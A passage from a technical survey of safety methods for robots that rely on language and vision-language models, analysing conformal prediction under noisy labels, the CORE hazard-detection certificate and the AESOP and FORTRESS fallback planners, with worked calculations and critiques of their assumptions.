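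Theory offers partial reassurance about random errors. Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, study an expert that replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels with random ones. Even in the long run, coverage then exceeds the target by about

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\left((1-\alpha) - \frac{\text{average set size}}{\text{number of labels}}\right).$$

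If 10% of labels are random and the sets hold two of five labels on average, coverage is about 5.6 points too high. The robot is then more cautious than it needs to be, because random labels rarely fit the image and so look like misses. Coverage is too low only when the sets contain nearly every label.

However, a detector's mistakes are not random. If Grounding-DINO and the robot's own model both mistake a person under a blanket for a sofa, the distance to the "true" label is small, so CoSMO counts the step as covered and lowers the threshold.

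CoSMO also consults the expert at every step, which would be expensive with a large cloud model. Wang and colleagues suggest asking the expert only when the robot is uncertain or its dictionary is inadequate. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) analyses learners that choose when to ask. But a robot that asked only when uncertain would never learn the true label of an object it had confidently misidentified.

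## CORE: safety rules written by a vision-language model that may miss hazards

In CoSMO, an expert supplies each safety distance along with the label. A language model can also write the rule, for instance that a robot carrying a cup of water should not pass over a laptop. The planner then depends on the model for the constraint as well as the object's name, so it has no constraint for any hazard the model overlooks. CORE, a system from February 2026, estimates how often the VLM misses a hazard and limits the robot's speed so that the VLM has enough chances to detect one.

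### Rules taken at face value

Earlier systems assume the model's interpretation is correct. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a safety filter for a robot arm. The filter uses 50 to 200 images with depth data to map the scene, then gives each object the label whose CLIP vector fits best. Given the object in the gripper and each object in the scene, GPT-4o judges which spatial relationships are unsafe (such as a cup of water above a laptop), whether the arm should be cautious nearby, and whether the gripper may rotate.

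Each kind of answer changes a different part of the filter. For "above the laptop", the program extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth closed surface around it. A function $g$ equals 1 on this surface and is larger outside it, so the barrier is $h = g - 1$. The function $\alpha$ in the CBF condition limits how fast $h$ may fall, and "caution" lowers it. In one demonstration, $\alpha$ was $h^2$ normally and $h^2/4$ with caution, so the arm could approach the same boundary at a quarter of the rate. AlphaAdj, another filter, adjusts $\alpha$ from the model's token probabilities. The rotation rule is only a penalty in the objective, so the cup can still tilt.

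Over 40 trajectories in which a person steered the arm, the semantic filter allowed no violations. A filter that used only geometry left the arm in violation 65% of the time when it carried water in a scene with books. In a kitchen, the semantic filter stopped a learned policy from putting a metal cup in the microwave, a mistake that KnowNo can avoid only by asking a person. However, Brunke and colleagues counted violations only against the constraints that GPT-4o had generated. Violations of a rule missing from that set would not have been counted, so the result is evidence that the controller enforces the rules it is given, but it doesn't show whether those rules are complete.

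They tested the rules separately against just over 50 correct constraints. When GPT-4o answered one question per prompt, it found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. When it had to produce the full list at once, these figures fell to 78% and 29%. Unnecessary constraints restrict the arm's movement, while a missing one could lead to a damaged laptop. The 99% may overestimate performance in new scenes, because the group adjusted the prompt until the results on its validation data were good enough.

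Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, leave the choice of rule to a person, who might tell a delivery robot to "be quiet around the patient's bed". GPT-4o translates the instruction into a template with fields for the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance and speed limits. A segmentation model finds the object, and a predictive filter calculates how safe the robot's future can still be:

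$$V = \max_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}}\ \min_{k}\ l(x_k).$$

Here $l(x_k)$ is the safety margin at step $k$, which is negative if the robot breaks a rule. The filter samples sequences of inputs and finds the smallest margin along each one. $V$ is the largest of these minimums. If the planner's command leads to a margin above 0.25, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, the robot follows the safest sequence found. Feng and colleagues give no formal guarantee that a safe state will always lead to another one, because the filter samples only some sequences over a short horizon. They rely on the robot being able to brake within a few steps.

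GPT-4o translated the instruction correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. In simulation, the robot obeyed the instructions in 93–100% of runs, depending on the type of constraint. It also reached its goal in 92% of runs when told not to pass beneath something, but in only 60% with vaguer hints such as "Fruits can fall from the trees". The simulated robot had perfect sensors and always knew its position. Feng and colleagues list missed detections among the remaining causes of failure. For example, if the segmentation model doesn't find a desk, the region beneath it isn't forbidden.

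An earlier system did pass a measure of uncertainty to the barrier. *Closing the Perception-Action Loop for Semantically Safe Navigation in Semi-Static Environments* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives each object in a map a consistency score, which estimates the likelihood that the object has not changed since the robot mapped it. One of its rules scales down the measured distance to objects with low scores. If the buffer is 0.3 metres and the rule halves the distance (invented figures), the robot has to stay 0.6 metres away. This helps with mapped objects that may have moved, such as a chair, but not with objects that the robot never mapped.

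### From a wet-floor sign to a barrier

CORE starts without a map, an instruction or a list of hazards. Suppose that its robot is crossing a hospital ward, and the planner's route leads past a wet-floor sign. Gemma 3 27B, an open VLM, receives the camera image and a prompt that describes general kinds of hazard without naming specific objects. It writes a short justification and then describes safe and unsafe regions with four operators:

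- ON marks a surface for travel, such as the floor.
- NEAR marks a solid object that the robot could hit, such as a rubbish bin.
- AROUND marks the vicinity of a hazard or a person.
- BETWEEN marks a gap that a row of objects closes off, such as a line of traffic cones.

Here the VLM should write that ON(floor) is safe and that NEAR(bin) and AROUND(wet-floor sign) are unsafe. SAM3, a segmentation model, then finds the pixels that belong to each object. For AROUND, CORE uses a 50-pixel kernel to widen the sign's outline by about 25 pixels on each side. It converts pixels to positions using the depth image. A pixel in column $u$ at depth $d$ lies $d(u-c_x)/f_x$ to the side of the camera's axis, where $c_x$ is the image's centre column and $f_x$ is the focal length, 275 pixels in simulation. The 25-pixel strip is therefore about 0.27 metres wide if the robot is 3 metres from the sign and 0.64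 metres if it is 7 metres away. Sundarsingh's planner and CoSMO fix their safety distances in metres, whereas CORE's buffer depends partly on where the robot was when it saw the sign.

A grid with 20-centimetre cells records how often each cell has appeared safe and how often unsafe, and a probability threshold of 0.5 determines whether the cell is classified as safe or unsafe. The barrier $h$ is the signed distance to the nearest unsafe region, positive outside and negative inside. A safety filter enforces the usual CBF condition with $\alpha(h) = 0.25h$ per second. A robot approaching the sign at 0.35 m/s keeps its speed until it is 1.4 metres from the unsafe region. At 0.4 metres, the filter limits its approach speed to 0.1 m/s.

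This depends on the VLM listing the sign. In one of five simulated runs of this task, it listed a bin and a table as obstacles but left out the sign, which was visible in the image, so the floor around the sign counted as safe.

### The probability of missing a hazard

CORE models such omissions with a function $m(r)$, a lower bound on the probability that one observation detects a hazard at relative position $r$ (in practice, its distance from the robot). It also allows a reserve $\gamma$, the share of situations in which the VLM may do worse than $m(r)$, for example because it doesn't recognise a particular kind of sign at all. The total risk budget is $\delta$.

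To turn detection probabilities into a statement about motion, the developers follow the quantity $c/(r+\ell)$, where $r$ is the distance to the nearest undetected hazard and $c$ and $\ell$ are positive constants. It grows as the robot approaches and reaches its maximum, $c/\ell$, when the robot enters the unsafe region. The theorem requires enough observations to keep its expected value low:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c}{r+\ell}\right] \le \frac{c(\delta-\gamma)}{\ell} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\text{the robot ever enters an unsafe region}) \le \delta.$$

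The proof uses Ville's inequality, which applies to any non-negative quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, never exceeds its current value. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches $k$ times its starting value is at most $1/k$. The maximum $c/\ell$ is $1/(\delta-\gamma)$ times the permitted level, so the robot enters an undetected unsafe region with probability at most $\delta-\gamma$. Adding $\gamma$ for cases where the detection bound fails gives an overall bound of $\delta$.

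In one version of the method, the robot stops and looks several times before each movement. If it finds nothing, a nearby hazard becomes less likely than a distant one, because a nearby hazard would have been easier to detect. This works only if detection improves at close range. If $m(r)$ is the same at every distance, repeated looks change neither the estimated distance to an undetected hazard nor the expected value.

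The developers use another version, which avoids the stop-start motion. It considers the worst case, in which the robot drives straight at a hazard from distance $D$ and makes $k$ evenly spaced observations on the way. Let $p_i$ be the probability that it first detects the hazard at a remaining distance of $r_i = D(k-i)/k$, and $p_{\text{miss}}$ the probability that it never does. After dividing by $c/\ell$, the condition is

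$$\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \frac{\ell}{\ell+r_i}\,p_i + p_{\text{miss}} \le \delta-\gamma.$$

The developers chose $D = 4$ metres, $k = 3$ and $\ell = 0.1$, with a detection probability of about 75% per observation. If the observations are independent, all three miss the hazard with probability $0.25^3$, or 1.6%. Late detections add 1.0%, so the left side is about 2.6%, which is within the 10% budget for the resulting guarantee, which the developers call a certificate.

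### A speed limit set by observations

The VLM needs time for each answer, so the number of observations depends on the robot's speed. If each answer takes $\tau$ seconds, a robot moving at speed $v$ gets $R/(v\tau)$ observations while it covers a distance $R$. If the theorem requires $k$ of them, the robot must obey

$$v \le \frac{R}{k\tau}.$$

In tests on separate images, Gemma 3 27B took 4.1 seconds per answer. Over 4 metres, the robot therefore gets about 4.9 observations at 0.2 m/s and 1.95 at 0.5 m/s, so only one complete observation is certain at the higher speed. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) also round down in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* when they count how many times an automatic braking system can measure the distance to an obstacle before it is too late to brake.

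| Speed | Observations in 4 m | Complete observations | All miss, if independent | All miss, if misses always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 4.9 | 4 | 0.4% | 25% |
| 0.35 m/s | 2.8 | 2 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.95 | 1 | 25% | 25% |

The table uses the 75% detection probability from the certificate. If misses are independent from frame to frame, slowing down from 0.5 to 0.2 m/s reduces the risk by a factor of about 60. If a sign missed in one frame is missed in every frame, slowing down does not reduce the risk.

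The developers calculated their certificate for a maximum speed of 0.35 m/s and a latency of about 3 seconds, which allows three observations. But on the running system, they measured an average of 4.37 seconds for the VLM and another 0.75 for segmentation and mapping. At that latency, the robot gets only two complete observations in 4 metres, and the left side of the condition rises to 7.1%. This still meets the 10% budget if $\gamma = 0$, but not if a third of the budget is held in reserve and $\ell$ stays at 0.1.

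The speed limit accounts only for the time spent waiting for information about undetected hazards. To handle slow models, AESOP instead keeps a fallback plan feasible until the answer arrives.

### Twelve tasks in simulation and six on Spot

The developers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In six tasks, the planner directed the robot toward a hazard, such as a zone behind traffic cones, the space within a metre of a working forklift, or the floor near a wet-floor sign. Six other tasks, for example driving through a narrow aisle, were safe, but an overly cautious robot would fail them. The developers ran each task five times from random starting positions. They then ran three safe and three unsafe tasks five times each in a laboratory with Spot, a four-legged robot.

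| System | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: oracle, with the correct rules from the start | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Simulation: CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Simulation: no context, with rules written before the run | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Simulation: geometric obstacle avoidance | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Spot: CORE | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Spot: geometric obstacle avoidance | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

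The geometric filter's zeros are not very informative, since the developers placed the goals so that obstacle avoidance alone would fail. The comparison with the oracle is more useful, and CORE came within one unsafe run of it. The no-context system's results also show that the VLM needs to see the scene. In that system, a language model wrote the rules in advance, and these generic rules worked only in obvious cases such as prominent warning signs.

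CORE presents the no-context system as similar to earlier methods, including Brunke's. That is a little unfair, because Brunke's filter asks GPT-4o about the objects it has mapped, but it lacks information about how they are arranged. A row of cones can close off an area even though each cone alone is harmless, and CORE's VLM can recognise this from the image.

In simulation, both failures on unsafe tasks happened because the VLM missed the hazard at first and gave the right rules too late to stop the robot. The safe task failed because errors in the depth image created a false obstacle, which the robot did not drive through.

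In three of the four failures on Spot, including both on unsafe tasks, CORE located or segmented objects incorrectly, so it put a constraint in the wrong place or misidentified an object. In the fourth, on a safe task, the VLM wrote an overly strict rule that blocked the robot. The developers derived $m(r)$ from the VLM's written answers alone, so the theorem does not cover errors in locating or segmenting objects.

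### Fast answers or accurate ones

The developers compared five VLMs on 100 images from their test environments. They also tested Gemma 3 27B with two shortened prompts, one without the instructions on how to reason about hazards (the safety logic) and one without the written justification before the answer. The last two columns of the table come from applying the independent-miss calculation to a robot that drives 4 metres at 0.35 m/s, and are not the developers' results.

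| Model | Unsafe regions correct | Safe regions correct | Time per answer | Complete observations | All miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 91% | 4.1 s | 2 | 2.3% |
| Same, without safety logic | 80% | 90% | 4.1 s | 2 | 4.0% |
| Same, without justification | 77% | 61% | 2.8 s | 4 | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67% | 83% | 2.2 s | 5 | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 73% | 77% | 26.6 s | 0 | no observation |
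| Llava 34B | 56% | 49% | 6.0 s | 1 | 44% |
| Llava 13B | 0% | 0% | 2.7 s | 4 | 100% |

The developers conclude that both parts of the prompt, the justification and the safety logic, are essential. The evidence for the justification is strong, since accuracy on safe regions fell by 30 points without it. The safety logic changed the results by 1 and 5 points, which could be chance with 100 images. Llava 13B scored zero because it never produced output in the required format.

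CORE uses the most accurate model, but by its own theory, a faster one would be a better choice. Gemma 3 12B misses a third of the hazards in a single image, but five independent observations with it are less likely to all miss a hazard than two with the larger model. If each model misses the same hazards every time, the robot overlooks 33% of hazards with Gemma 3 12B and 15% with the larger model. Which model is better therefore depends on how strongly the misses are correlated, which the developers did not measure.

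Accuracy on single images can also mislead because it counts a correct warning even when the warning comes too late to protect anyone, such as after the robot has entered the wet area. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested three VLMs on 34,912 frames of recorded robot navigation. Qwen classified the situations best overall, but in several configurations InternVL was better at warning early.

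### What the 90% certificate rests on

The detection probability comes from Gemma's 85% score on unsafe regions. The developers took a lower bound of 75% to allow for the small sample. The certificate uses this figure at practically every distance up to 4 metres, although the theorem allows the detection rate to vary with distance. It also assigns the same 75% to a clear image and to a blurred one in which a bin half covers the sign.

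The developers name this as a limitation and hope for models that report their uncertainty frame by frame. Such reports may help less than it seems. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) found that the lowest detection confidence in each planning cycle explained 9.1% of the variation in risk, while the distance to the nearest obstacle explained 36.8%. A margin based on confidence alone would have been smallest for the closest and most dangerous class of obstacle. Detection scores also don't help with omissions, because if the VLM never writes "wet-floor sign", the filter has no confidence score to check.

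The reserve $\gamma$ is meant for cases where the 75% is too optimistic. CORE describes setting aside a third of the risk budget for $\gamma$, but its detailed calculation sets $\gamma$ to zero, which the paper acknowledges is not conservative. Under the paper's cautious alternative, in which the VLM fails completely in 25% of contexts and works almost perfectly in the rest, the guarantee falls from 90% to 75%.

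The trials can't show which figure is right. CORE handled 28 of 30 unsafe runs safely in simulation, or 93%, and the paper presents this as support for the certificate. But a robot with a true rate of 85% would do at least as well about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is 78% to 99% for the simulation and 60% to 98% for Spot's 13 of 15. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate exceeds 90% would take 61 runs with no more than two failures. These calculations also assume that the runs are independent, but the 30 simulated runs were five repetitions of six tasks. The VLM's calibration images came from the same experimental setup, so a new hospital would be a harder test.

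The word "ever" in the theorem is also a problem, because risk can accumulate across hazards. Suppose the robot drives straight at ten hazards in turn, with three independent observations of each. It has a 1.6% chance of missing each one, but a 15% chance of missing at least one. Ville's inequality would rule out this accumulation only if the expected value of $c/(r+\ell)$ never rose above its current value, whatever had happened before. The proof allows it to rise when the robot is far from danger, as long as it stays below the permitted level. The robot can then run the full permitted risk again at each new hazard. The certificate is easier to defend for a single approach to one hazard, which is what each unsafe task tested.

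The theorem also assumes that one detection is enough to mark a cell unsafe. If the grid instead compares how often a cell appeared safe and unsafe, a sign that the VLM misses twice and detects once is marked safe. With a 75% chance of detection in each of three independent observations, the VLM detects the sign in a majority of them in 84% of approaches, so the failure rate is 16% instead of 1.6%. The real rate depends on how many times the segmentation reuses each of the VLM's answers. A map that kept a cell unsafe after a single detection would fit the theorem better, but false alarms would then block the robot more often.

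### Misses that repeat

Successive images of the same sign are nearly identical, so a VLM that overlooks it once is likely to do so again. Vaicenavicius and colleagues refuse to assume independence in their braking example, even though their perception system processes each frame separately. Without knowledge of how the errors depend on each other, they can use only the bound

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ observations miss}) \le \min_{j} P(\text{observation } j \text{ misses}).$$

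More observations then reduce the bound only if one is better than the rest, such as a clear view at close range. With CORE's constant 75%, the bound is 25% at any speed.

A real VLM probably falls between these two extremes. If it never recognises 10% of hazards and misses the others 17% of the time, independently in each image, its average miss rate is about 25%, as in the certificate. After three observations, it has still missed about 10.4% of the hazards, which exceeds the 10% budget even before late detections are added. Driving more slowly would barely help, because almost all of the remaining misses are hazards that the VLM can't recognise. A reserve of $\gamma = 0.1$ would describe this robot correctly, but would leave none of the budget for ordinary misses.

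A robot with a given average number of errors can be safe or dangerous, depending on how the errors are spread over time. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. In the simulation, the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps between detections were short. The longest gap mattered as well as the average. For CORE, the corresponding measurement would be the distance the robot travels towards a hazard before the hazard first appears in the VLM's output.

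Dixit and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by calibrating on the worst error in each environment. CORE could do the same with whole approaches to a hazard, recording for each one whether the robot found the hazard in time. Repeated misses of the same sign would then count as one failure, and errors in the depth image or the segmentation would count too. This would require more data collection, since each approach would provide only one result instead of several images.

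### Hazards that come into view late

Under the certificate, the robot has 4 metres in which to notice a hazard. But a sign just behind a corner may come into view only 2 metres away. At 0.35 m/s, that leaves less than 6 seconds, enough for one complete answer from the VLM. The VLM's accuracy on images with visible hazards does not measure how often hazards come into view this late.

CORE's treatment of depth data makes the problem worse. It discards measurements within 3 metres of the robot, because nearby objects block the camera's view and lead the VLM to make more mistakes, and those beyond 7 metres, where depth estimates are poor. If the sign first appears 4 metres away, the robot reaches the 3-metre limit in 2.9 seconds, which is less time than the VLM needs for one answer. The calculation behind the certificate is based on observations at 4, 2.7 and 1.3 metres, but CORE would discard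 the last two.

*Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o found 18 of 19 hazards and missed only a gas cylinder hidden behind another object. More images from the same direction would not have helped. The robot would have needed to move sideways, or to treat the hidden space as unsafe until it could see there, as Dixit's robot does.

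A moving hazard can also close the distance itself. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s while it drives at 0.2 m/s, they cover the 4 metres between them in 2.5 seconds, before Gemma 3 27B has produced its first answer. Slowing the robot cannot prevent this, because the person would reach it in less than 3 seconds even if it stood still. CORE's geometric obstacle avoidance may prevent a collision, but the rule to leave people extra room would arrive too late.

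## AESOP: keeping fallback plans feasible while a language model decides

CORE limits a robot's speed so that its VLM gets enough chances to notice a hazard. A slow model causes another problem once something looks wrong. Suppose a delivery drone is about to land on a roof and there is burning debris on the landing pad. A language model can work out from a description of the scene that the drone should land elsewhere, but by the time it answers, the drone may have passed the last field where it could have landed.

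*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) makes this delay part of the planning problem. In its system, AESOP, a small model checks every observation for anything unusual. If it flags something, AESOP queries a large language model, and MPC keeps several fallback plans feasible until the answer arrives. AESOP is an early result that relied on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but its planning method works with any model with a known maximum response time.

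### Two earlier systems from the same group

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a car driving behind a truck that carries unlit traffic lights. The car's detector correctly reports a stream of traffic lights, which a car should normally obey. No single component has failed, but the car still misinterprets the scene. This is a semantic anomaly, and the paper uses a language model to recognise such cases from a text description. It does not address how a moving car should use an answer that arrives late.

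The planning part of AESOP comes from *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023). The paper's controller is designed to keep a robot safe if its vision network fails. Recovery sets are sets of states where the robot can stay safe without that network, such as a drone standing on the ground. The controller changes the normal plan only as much as needed to ensure that the robot can always reach one of these sets. A monitor calibrated with conformal prediction triggers the fallback when the network's errors become too large.

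### Comparing a scene with past experience

AESOP's detector needs a record of normal operation. An object detector describes each recorded scene in words, and an embedding model turns the description and the robot's current task into a vector $e_i$. During operation, AESOP computes the vector $e_t$ for the current scene and compares it with the record:

$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i^\top e_t}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_t\|}.$$

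The score is low if the robot has encountered something similar before. Most of the tests used the five closest matches instead of one. Sinha and colleagues scored each normal scene against all the others and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of normal scenes have a match with a similarity of at least 0.90. If the closest match for the burning landing pad has a similarity of 0.81, the detector raises an alarm.

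With this calibration, about 5% of normal scenes will trigger a false alarm, provided they resemble the recorded ones. The calibration does not limit missed anomalies, because its data contain no anomalies. In a system that runs ten times a second, a 5% rate would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average if errors were independent from frame to frame. For the hardware tests, the group instead chose a threshold that caught at least 90% of the anomalies in a separate set of recordings.

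### Judging whether an anomaly matters

Many anomalies are harmless, such as an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground near the landing pad. After an alarm, the language model receives the scene description and the available fallbacks. It then selects whether the robot should continue or take a specific fallback.

Sinha and colleagues tested this judgement on written scenarios for an air taxi. They measured response times separately, on the hardware system.

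| Model | Dangerous anomalies recognised | Harmless anomalies judged dangerous | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 89% | 10% | 18.9 s |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 82% | 28% | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% | not reported |
| Llama 2 7B, immediate answer | 52% | 46% | not reported |

GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes when it reasoned before answering, but the reasoning accounts for much of the delay. The test covered only whether to fall back, not whether the model would pick the right fallback.

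### Plans that agree until the answer arrives

At every time step $t$, the MPC plans a normal trajectory, numbered 0, and one recovery trajectory for each fallback in a set $\mathcal{Y}$. Each fallback $i$ has a recovery region $\mathcal{X}_R^i$, such as an alternative landing site. With a planning horizon of $T$ steps and a maximum response time of $K$ steps, where $K < T$, the problem is

$$\min\ C(x^0,u^0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad
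\begin{aligned}
& x^i_{t+T+1} \in \mathcal{X}_R^i && \text{for } i \in \mathcal{Y},\\
& u^i_t = u^0_t && \text{for } i \in \mathcal{Y},\\
& u^i_{t:t+K} = u^j_{t:t+K} && \text{for } i,j \in \mathcal{Y}.
\end{aligned}$$

All trajectories must also start at the robot's current state and obey its dynamics and limits. The cost $C$ depends only on the normal trajectory, so the robot follows its task as closely as the constraints allow.

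The first constraint requires every recovery trajectory to end in its region. The second gives the normal plan and the recovery plans the same first input, so the robot's next move can't rule out any fallback in $\mathcal{Y}$. The third makes the recovery plans identical for the language model's whole response time, because the model hasn't chosen a fallback yet and the robot needs a course that keeps all of them feasible.

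After an alarm, the controller keeps solving this problem but reduces $K$ and $T$ by one at each step. When the answer arrives, the robot either returns to its task or commits to the chosen region.

### A drone with two places to stop

Suppose a drone is flying at 4 m/s over a field that ends 9 metres ahead. A road lies beyond the field, and a car park begins 14 metres ahead of the drone. The drone can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s². Its two fallbacks are to stop over the field or over the car park within 6 seconds, ready to land. The detector raises an alarm, and the language model takes 2 seconds to answer.

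| During the 2-second wait | Position and speed afterwards | Can stop over the field | Can stop over the car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 8 m, 4 m/s | No | Yes |
| Slow down by 1 m/s² | 6 m, 2 m/s | Yes | Yes |
| Brake fully | 4 m, 0 m/s | Yes | No |

If the drone keeps its speed, it needs another 4 metres to stop and overshoots the field. Even if it then turns back, it can get back only as far as the 10-metre mark in the time left. If it brakes fully, it can cover at most 8 metres in the remaining 4 seconds, which leaves it over the road. Slowing down gently keeps both fallbacks feasible, and the third constraint makes the planner search for such a course.

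If the model took 4 seconds, the drone would have only 2 seconds left after the answer. The places where it could then stop are at most 4 metres apart, but the field and the car park are 5 metres apart, so no course would keep both within reach and the planner would have to give one up. With a single fallback, the delay matters much less, because the drone can start moving towards it immediately.

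### What the guarantee assumes

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planning problem has a solution at the start, the robot always obeys its limits and at least one fallback remains feasible. If the language model chooses a fallback that was feasible at the time of the alarm, the robot reaches that fallback's region within $T+1$ steps and stays there.

The proof reuses the previous plan. After one step, the rest of that plan still leads to the recovery region, and the robot can extend it by staying there. But the extended plans agree for one step less than before, so the proof doesn't guarantee that two fallbacks remain compatible during normal flight. The robot may have only one fallback left when an alarm occurs, although several usually stayed available in the group's experiments.

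The recovery regions must be known in advance, and the robot must be able to remain in them indefinitely. The theorem assumes that they are safe. If people have gathered on the alternative landing site, the planner still treats it as a valid fallback unless the language model detects them.

The theorem also assumes an exact model of the robot's motion, whereas the 2023 controller allowed for bounded disturbances. In the hardware tests, air flowing back from the surface pushed the drone upwards near the alternative landing site, an effect its model did not include. The position-tracking system also had a blind spot there.

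The response time must never exceed $K$. To choose this bound for the hardware tests, Sinha and colleagues ran 500 queries on GPT-3.5 and used the 95th percentile of the response times, 4.3 seconds. About one query in 20 therefore took longer, although none did during the flights. AESOP has no rule for late answers, and they leave this to future work. They couldn't have used GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning in this setup, because its average response time of 18.9 seconds exceeded the 10-second planning horizon.

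### Small embedding models against GPT-4

In the air-taxi scenarios, the detector was 94% accurate with Mistral, an embedding model with seven billion parameters, and 93% accurate with MPNet, which has 110 million. GPT-4 was 86% accurate with step-by-step reasoning and 75% accurate without it.

The comparison favours the embedding models because they had access to the record of normal operation and GPT-4 did not. The record also covered nearly every ordinary object in the scenarios. In the tests, accuracy depended more on the variety of objects in the record than on the number of scenes, so a robot with limited experience would probably do worse.

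Results were more mixed on simulated driving scenes, where the anomalies included a stop sign printed on a billboard and the truck carrying unlit traffic lights.

| Detector | Input | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Corrected object list | 95% | 5% |
| MPNet | Corrected object list | 69% | 5% |
| CLIP | Image | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP, unfamiliar routes | Image | 99% | 57% |
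| GPT-4V, step-by-step reasoning | Image | 89% | 10% |

Mistral's accuracy depended heavily on the corrected lists. With the object detector's raw output, it was at best 70%, partly because the detector reported anomalies that weren't there and missed real ones. The group attributes these errors to the artificial look of the simulated images and expects better results with real cameras.

CLIP does not need an object list, but it reacts to visual novelty as well as meaning. When the record contained no normal scenes from the test routes, CLIP raised false alarms on more than half of the normal images, while Mistral's false-alarm rate rose to only 19%.

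The need for speed limits the choice of model. On the drone's computer, MPNet took 0.028 seconds and Mistral took 0.32 seconds, but MPNet missed nearly a third of the driving anomalies even with a perfect object list.

### Simulated and real flights

In 500 simulated flights, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment, and the language model had up to 1.5 seconds to choose a landing area. AESOP reached the chosen area every time. A planner that looked for a route only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15% of flights, and a version of the 2023 controller that ignored the delay succeeded in 23%.

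The 100% success rate is expected, because the simulation satisfied the theorem's assumptions. It measures whether the drone reached the area the model chose, not whether the choice was right. The 1.5-second limit came from another group's measurements of GPT-4 with a conversational prompt, and it is shorter than both averages that Sinha and colleagues measured.

The other two planners were also weak baselines because they continued the mission until the answer arrived. The original 2023 controller starts its fallback as soon as the monitor triggers. A comparison with a drone that did this without consulting a language model would have shown how much the language model adds.

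The group then flew a real drone at up to 1 m/s. Its task was to land on a red box, with a blue box and a holding zone as fallbacks. It landed on the blue box when another drone occupied the red one, and went to the holding zone when both were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered an alarm, but GPT-3.5 classified it as harmless and the drone resumed its landing. The flights showed that the parts work together at about ten updates a second, but the group reports no success rates for them.

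### Missed anomalies and wrong choices

If the detector misses the burning debris, AESOP never queries the language model. The planner still keeps a fallback plan feasible, but nothing triggers it, so the drone lands in the fire. The theorem still holds because the limits the planner enforces don't include fire.

If the language model classifies the fire as harmless, the result is the same. If it selects a crowded car park over an empty field, the theorem guarantees that the drone will reach the car park. Both stages must work, so their errors combine. If their errors were independent, a detector that catches 95% of dangerous anomalies and a language model that recognises 89% of those would together handle about 85%.

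The language model's answer also reflects the scene at the time of the alarm. AESOP does not query the model again while it waits, and it does not revisit the choice of fallback once it has committed to one. If a person walks onto the alternative landing site in the meantime, only a separate collision constraint could protect them.

A harmless object can slow the drone down repeatedly, because AESOP does not store the model's decisions. Even after the model has dismissed the keyboard, it can trigger another alarm. Sinha and colleagues suggest adding dismissed anomalies to the record, but if the model wrongly dismissed a hazard, the detector would then miss it the next time.

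### FORTRESS: thinking before the alarm

Members of the group later moved most of the slow reasoning to before the emergency with FORTRESS, presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025). During normal operation, a VLM looks for possible fallback sites, such as empty flat roofs, and a language model lists general dangers, such as "high temperature" or "worker injury". After an alarm, FORTRESS plans a route to one of these sites that avoids regions associated with the dangers.

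It defines the regions by comparing embeddings. For a danger $\phi$ and a position $x$, let $D_\phi(x)$ be one minus the cosine similarity between the description of nearby objects and the name of the danger. The constraint is

$$\theta_\phi(x) = \Delta_\phi - D_\phi(x) \le 0.$$

The threshold $\Delta_\phi$ is calibrated on descriptions of safe scenes so that most of them satisfy the constraint. A ladder may be acceptable, but a person on a ladder is too close in meaning to "worker injury", so the planner avoids the area around them. As in AESOP's detector, this calibration limits false alarms but not misses.

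On a drone, FORTRESS took 5.8 seconds to find sites and 3.7 to 15.7 seconds to list dangers, depending on the model, but it did both in advance. After the alarm, it needed 0.011 seconds to check for dangers and 1.28 seconds on average to plan. In simulation, it found safe plans to land on roofs more than 90% of the time. A planner based on AESOP avoided physical obstacles but sometimes flew close to people or fire engines on the roofs.

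The choice of embedding model had a large effect. Qwen2 recognised 82% of unsafe descriptions in data from a walking robot at a building site, compared with 59% for Voyage AI, but Voyage AI did better on synthetic data for boats, with 97% to Qwen2's 78%. An engineer would need examples of unsafe scenes to know which model to use, although the method is meant to work without them. FORTRESS also starts planning only after the alarm, so it lacks AESOP's constraint that keeps a fallback reachable before then.

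### A fallback at sea when the model is late

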